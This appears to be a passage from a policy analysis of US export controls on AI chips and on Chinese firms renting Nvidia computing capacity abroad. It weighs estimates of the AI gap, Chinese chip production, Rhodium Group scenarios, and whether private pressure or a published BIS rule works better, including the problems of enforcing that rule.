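Keeping developers on US chips does not necessarily keep them on US models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind the US lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. When a Brazilian company runs Alibaba's model on rented Nvidia chips, it helps Nvidia's business but hurts American developers of competing models. This helps explain why two American companies, Nvidia and Anthropic, disagree about renting, since each has a commercial interest in its own position.

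The two sides also disagree about how to use access to rented chips as a bargaining tool. Supporters of limits think Chinese companies care less about licences to buy chips when they can rent better ones, so closing off rentals would make those licences more valuable. Opponents answer that the threat of a cutoff is itself a bargaining tool, which Washington can use only once.

A cutoff also invites retaliation. China's rare earth restrictions of 2025 were partly a response to US export controls on subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Tan, including those the US defence industry needs.

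### Whether earlier controls slowed Chinese AI

Most recent estimates put Chinese models some months behind American ones. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the US leads by six to nine months and has about seven times as much computing power. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the lead at several months or more. But Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence found in 2026 that China appeared to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. These estimates differ less than they seem to, since a lead of a few months can look like almost nothing in a yearly comparison.

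These estimates don't show what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Lower spending explains some of the gap. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone. On those figures, Alibaba would probably have owned far fewer chips than Microsoft even if it could have bought them freely.

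Chinese executives nevertheless say the chip limits hurt. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described restricted access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money. Liang's models were doing well at the time, so he had little reason to use the controls as an excuse, though other executives may sometimes do so.

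Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the gap to grow to nine months from three to six. He points out that Chinese developers are losing smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, which they had used to train their own, all at the same time. So even if the gap does reach nine months, it will not be clear how much of the delay came from the limit on renting.

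### Whether they sped up Chinese chip making

A Tech Policy Press article argues that the controls are creating a stronger competitor. Companies cannot rely on a product that the next regulation might make unavailable, so many Chinese firms have invested in domestic alternatives, and Chinese chipmakers are gaining market share.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives a well-known example of Washington underestimating Chinese chipmakers. In September 2023, less than a year after the first controls on AI chips, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The controls were meant to keep Chinese manufacturers from getting below 14 to 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). But SMIC had already produced a simpler 7-nanometre chip by the summer of 2022, so the October 2022 controls cannot have started that work, though earlier US sanctions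 on Huawei may have.

China still produces few AI chips. Feith cited estimates that in 2026 the US side would produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, roughly 1% to 2% as many. Cottier estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

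The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips more than the supply of them. Chinese companies want domestic chips because they cannot count on Nvidia's, but separate US limits on chipmaking equipment make it harder for SMIC to produce enough. In the CSIS study *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting US lead, and recommends combining narrow restrictions with steady investment in American innovation.

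### How much depended on rented chips

King thinks Chinese companies probably rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents, near the bottom of her range. She calculates that renting could be adding more than 60% to the computing power they have in China. A ChinaTalk simulation she cites puts the rented amount at about 1 million, which would add at least 80%. On either estimate, rented chips would make up around two fifths of the total, a larger share than ChinaTalk's own estimate of the total implies.

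Chinese companies behaved as if they needed the capacity. On 12 November Reuters reported that several were trying to reserve chips abroad before Washington tightened its rules. One big cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve capacity, and smaller AI developers were considering Southeast Asia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Companies that expected Huawei to meet their needs would have had little reason to hurry, though Reuters relied on three unnamed people for its report.

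Rhodium Group has estimated how different policies would affect Chinese companies' access to computing power. In the first scenario, the United States makes a deal with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the large American cloud providers. In the second, the United States strictly limits renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows the computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

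| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth of Chinese chip making | 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through large US clouds | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement of all controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is completely right that strict controls cause fast growth in Chinese chip making and that renting would have kept it slow, the United States has a fivefold advantage in 2030 under either policy. If he is only partly right, strict controls leave the United States further ahead than renting would.

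This is a serious problem for the dependence argument, at least until 2030. It is weaker evidence about later years, when a China with a large chip industry would no longer need Nvidia and could sell chips to other countries. The second scenario also combines three measures, so the table does not show the effect of limiting rentals alone.

Smuggling could undo much of that effect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That is over three times the power for computers at DayOne's Nusajaya campus. In both of Rhodium's scenarios, the United States has to stop smuggling and unregulated renting before it can have a coherent policy. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios.

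### Private pressure and a published rule

Private pressure, such as officials reportedly put on Oracle, can work very quickly. Oracle dropped the lease within five weeks of the first press report, while the House first passed a bill on remote access in 2024 and BIS did not act until two years later. But most of that time was spent deciding whether to act. Once the administration had decided, the rule took effect three days after BIS released the text. The rule also covers thousands of possible contracts, whereas officials who rely on phone calls have to learn of each lease and contact each provider.

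The two methods also differ in what other companies can learn from them. A provider in Johor that read about Oracle's cancellation could not tell whether Washington objected to Tencent, the number of chips or the country. Since 19 November, it has been able to compare the total computing power of its chips with a published threshold. BIS decides case by case above that threshold, so the outcome there is still uncertain.

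Private pressure is also unfair to the companies that receive it. Oracle reportedly lost a $7 billion contract, but there are no reports that officials asked Datasection or Nscale to give up Tencent. American companies with federal contracts are the easiest to pressure, so private pressure can send business to their foreign competitors. BIS applies its data centre control to both American and foreign providers, although its five-country requirement favours American ones.

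A company that gives in to a private request from officials has almost nothing to challenge in court, because there may be no written order. The customer, who loses the most, may never learn what the officials said, and journalists and members of Congress may not either.

Companies can comment on specific parts of a published rule, and Morrison Foerster is already advising them on which parts to raise. But they have limited power to challenge it in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual court review of federal agencies. A company would generally have to argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can appeal, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs BIS.

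Even a published rule can be written without proper consultation. In January 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the Biden administration had rushed out the AI Diffusion Rule without meaningful advice from the industry.

One advantage of private pressure is that it gives Beijing less to respond to. China threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released its rule, but there was no comparable public reaction when Tencent lost its lease. If Washington wants to stop one unusually worrying contract during trade talks, a quiet request may do less damage. But for a market with many providers and long contracts, the published rule is much better, despite its flaws.

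### Enforcing the limit

To apply the rule, a supplier has to know who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. Ownership is easy to establish for Tencent but much harder for a private company with several layers of owners in different countries. Alibaba's reported use of Megaspeed's chips became known because journalists saw internal documents, which an ordinary server maker cannot expect to see. Tan suggested starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, which providers can identify more easily. BIS instead applied the rule to every company with a Chinese parent.

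The supplier also needs to know how much computing power those customers use across all the sites that BIS counts as linked. The total can change every week as customers come and go. Tan proposed that BIS examine only clusters large enough to train frontier models, which would leave far fewer cases to review. BIS chose a threshold that about 758 H200s can reach, so many more providers have to track their customers' use.

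The exception for commercial recommender systems may be the hardest part to enforce. Some recommender systems use the same kinds of neural networks as language models, and a shopping assistant can both hold a conversation and choose products. BIS could judge a system by its design, its main purpose or the share of chip time that goes to recommendations, and these tests would give different answers. Any of them would require providers to learn more about their customers' work than most say they do now. Tan had warned before the rule that limits based on the content of the work would put this burden on cloud companies, and noted that regulators could avoid some of it by restricting particular chips instead.

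BIS has few people to check the answers. According to Tan, assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, have found that hardware controls alone stretch BIS. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Since then BIS has taken on H200 licences for China, new licences for five countries, and applications from existing data centres that need an answer by 17 February.

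BIS, a small agency, is relying on others to do much of the enforcement in a large market. It expects suppliers to investigate their customers, and it has warned governments that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence requirements, Stan reported.

More staff would not solve every problem. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after it began investigating Megaspeed. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce held up the listing for months despite pressure from other officials. If those reports are right, the delay was due more to politics than to a shortage of investigators.
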